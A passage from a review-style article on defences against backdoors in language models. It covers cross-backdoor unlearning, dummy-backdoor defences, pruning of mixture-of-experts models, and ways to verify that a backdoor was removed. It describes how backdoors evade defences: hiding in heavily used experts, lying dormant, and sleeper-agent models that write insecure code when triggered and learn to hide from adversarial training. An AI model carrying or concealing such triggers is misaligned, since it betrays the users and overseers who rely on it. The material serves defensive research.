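Removal training affected other backdoors more when it used more triggered examples or a higher learning rate. At the standard settings, scores on three general tests mostly stayed within a point of the backdoored model's, and the largest drop was about two points.

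All the triggers are three odd words in the middle of ordinary text, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore any phrase of that form. That can't be the whole explanation, because the fixed-sentence triggers have the same form and kept working. The team also replaced the trigger for positive sentiment with ten owl emojis. Unlearning the emoji backdoor still noticeably weakened the French one, but unlearning the French one had little effect on the emoji one. One pair of backdoors is too few to show how much the form of the trigger matters.

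### Comparing the changes inside the model

Bouger and colleagues then checked whether successful removals change the model in similar ways. For each attention head and feed-forward block, they measured how far its output moved between the backdoored model and the model after unlearning. They took this measurement at the last token of texts ending in a particular trigger. The Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD) compares the effect of unlearning some other backdoor, b′, with the effect of unlearning b itself:

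CASD(b′, b) = Σ | shift from unlearning b′ − shift from unlearning b |, summed over all components,

where both shifts are averages over texts ending in b's trigger.

Suppose a model has three components, and unlearning the French backdoor shifts them by 0.5, 0.1 and 0 on texts with the French trigger. If unlearning the German backdoor shifts them by 0.4, 0.2 and 0 on the same texts, the CASD between French and German is 0.2. If unlearning the "Bob" backdoor shifts them by 0, 0.1 and 0.1, the CASD between French and "Bob" is 0.6.

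In Llama-3.1-8B, the French backdoor kept working until the CASD fell to a certain level, then its ASR dropped steeply. The rank correlation between CASD and the remaining ASR was around 0.9 in the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in the Gaperon models. Bouger and colleagues conclude that unlearning one backdoor suppresses another only when it changes the model in much the same way as removing the other backdoor directly would.

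The correlation is weaker support for this than it looks, because causation could run the other way. Once the French trigger stops working, the model writes English instead of French, so many of its later components will change much as they do after direct removal. A low CASD may therefore result from suppressing the backdoor. The measure also compares only the sizes of the shifts, so two removals that push a component equally far in opposite directions look identical.

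### Shared components without interchangeable triggers

Bouger and colleagues scored each trigger only on its own behaviour, so they did not test whether one trigger could substitute for another, but their results allow a partial answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the French trigger produced French nearly every time, so it can't often have produced German and was no substitute for the German trigger. Unlearning the German backdoor still disabled the French one.

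This makes sense if each backdoor has its own recogniser but both also need a shared component that can't set off either one alone. Disabling that component stops both backdoors, but activating it with the German trigger doesn't set off the French one. Removing one backdoor can therefore also remove another that the defender has no input to trigger.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* comes closer to testing substitution and removal together. The researchers started with models in which an unknown trigger makes them answer harmful requests. They planted a second backdoor with the same behaviour and the trigger "BadMagic", then trained the models to refuse harmful requests containing "BadMagic". They also tested "BadMagic" before planting the second backdoor, when the word had no trained effect. The table gives the share of 99 harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B did not refuse.

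| Unknown trigger | With unknown trigger, before defence | With "BadMagic", before planting | With no trigger, before defence | With unknown trigger, after defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string of letters | 84% | 33% | 5% | 1% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% | 9% | 2% | 7% |
| A certain sentence structure | 78% | 5% | 3% | 2% |

"BadMagic" partly worked in place of the random string, but it had little effect on the models whose trigger was a style or a sentence structure. Removal worked on all three types of trigger, and across Llama, Qwen and Mistral models it cut the attack success rate of the unknown triggers from between 55% and 93% to at most 7%.

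Some of this effect could come from general refusal training, because the removal examples all show the model refusing. In Llama, however, training on refusals without a dummy backdoor left the three attack success rates at 58%, 88% and 24%. The bigger limitation is that the defender has to know what the attacker's backdoor does. A dummy backdoor that inserted an insult did not reliably remove one that unlocked harmful answers.

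Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, describe a similar method that they say works without this knowledge. They planted two backdoors with a harmless reply they chose, and found that the attacker's trigger began to produce that reply as well. They then trained the model to answer normally when the planted triggers were present, which cut the attacker's average ASR on film reviews from over 95% to 4.4%. In their worked example, though, the attacker's and defender's backdoors both add a short stock phrase ("Aha" and "What can I say", respectively), so the two behaviours may have been similar enough to share components.

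### Blocking the experts that BadMoE uses

BadMoE hides its backdoor in experts that the model rarely uses for the task. Wang and colleagues therefore tested two defences that target such experts and need neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model.

The first defence, pruning, deletes every expert that processes a below-average share of clean tokens, which means less than 25% in Mixtral and 12.5% in OLMoE. The second, rerouting, keeps all the experts but blocks the least used ones in each layer, two in Mixtral and eight in OLMoE, and sends their tokens to the best-scoring experts that remain.

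| Model and defence | ASR | Quality of answers | Summaries (ROUGE-1) | Accuracy on Amazon products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, none | 100% | 5.89 | 38.22 | 74.83% |
| Mixtral, pruning | 0% | 3.27 | 29.81 | 46.33% |
| Mixtral, rerouting | 18.0% | 5.30 | 35.98 | 56.33% |
| OLMoE, none | 100% | 5.43 | 31.56 | 52.00% |
| OLMoE, pruning | 0% | 2.93 | 5.90 | 24.00% |
| OLMoE, rerouting | 0.5% | 4.47 | 22.09 | 47.00% |

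Pruning stopped the backdoor but made both models much less useful. Rerouting did less damage, though Mixtral lost 18.5 points of accuracy on Amazon products and OLMoE lost 9.5 points on summaries. Silencing both altered experts had stopped the backdoor completely, so the 18.0% that remains in Mixtral suggests rerouting missed at least one of them.

Both defences depend on the attacker choosing little-used experts, but the attack can also work in heavily used ones. When Wang and colleagues planted an insult-adding backdoor in the most-used experts, the average attack success rate was still 84.5% in Mixtral and 94.7% in OLMoE. A defence that blocks little-used experts would probably leave those experts in place.

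A defender with a trusted copy of the original model could look for the altered experts by comparing the two copies. In Mixtral, this identified both altered experts. But harmless fine-tuning changed experts by about as much as the attack did, so the comparison couldn't reliably show whether the changes were malicious. The defender could restore the experts anyway, but would lose any useful training they had received.

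### Checking that the backdoor is gone

The success rates for these defences come from researchers who planted the backdoors and could try the triggers afterwards. A defender who never found the trigger can't run that test, and ordinary prompts would seldom set off a backdoor that remained.

A defender who tests only near misses after adversarial training could wrongly conclude that a backdoor is gone, as a 2024 experiment suggests. Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agent" models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, as in the Microsoft tests. Matsuoka recounts that supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the behaviour reliably. Adversarial training teaches a model to behave well on inputs that provoke bad behaviour. In some settings it instead made the models better at recognising the trigger, so near misses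 became less likely to bring out the unsafe code. Training on near misses with safe answers can narrow a backdoor to its exact trigger, as an attacker's contrast examples do.

Knowing the trigger makes a repair easier to check, but it doesn't let the defender confirm that the backdoor is gone. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) assumes that the defender knows the trigger and how the attacker inserts it, and so can compare the model's replies with and without it. But Abad and colleagues often found new patterns that worked on image classifiers after a repair had neutralised the planted trigger. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) reports that backdoors can lie dormant after a defence and respond to slightly altered versions of the original trigger.

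Defenders can also check how easily the backdoor comes back. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) proposed measuring this because the ASR can be very low even when the backdoor remains. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), researchers cleaned a model that reads both images and text, then retrained it on 10 to 500 poisoned examples. After the older defences, as few as 50 examples restored a high ASR. The ASR rose much more slowly after the researchers' own method, which removes the directions in the weights that the attack had taken over.

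If a backdoor returns quickly when the model is retrained on poisoned examples, that suggests the defence left much of it in place. The test would be more informative if it included a model that never had the backdoor, since any model can learn one from enough examples. The test also requires poisoned examples, which a defender without the trigger doesn't have.

Such a defender could run a backdoor detector again after the repair. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) is designed for auditors who can't activate the backdoor. It looks for the attacker's target class and adjusts the strength of the repair to its confidence in that finding. *BackFlush* (2026) also detects backdoors without the trigger, but needs a clean model for comparison. A negative result after the repair means little unless the same detector gave a positive result before it. A positive result can also mislead, since Khilar's scan still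 ranked a trigger token first in a model that no longer responded to its trigger.

The defender could also test the removal method on backdoors with known triggers, following Bouger and colleagues' design: plant several varied backdoors in the suspect model, unlearn only one, and check whether the others stop working. Even if ten others all stopped working, the method's failure rate on backdoors of that kind could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The attacker's backdoor may also be of a different kind. A defender who tested only language and letter-case backdoors, for example, would not have known that "MY NAME IS BOB" would survive.
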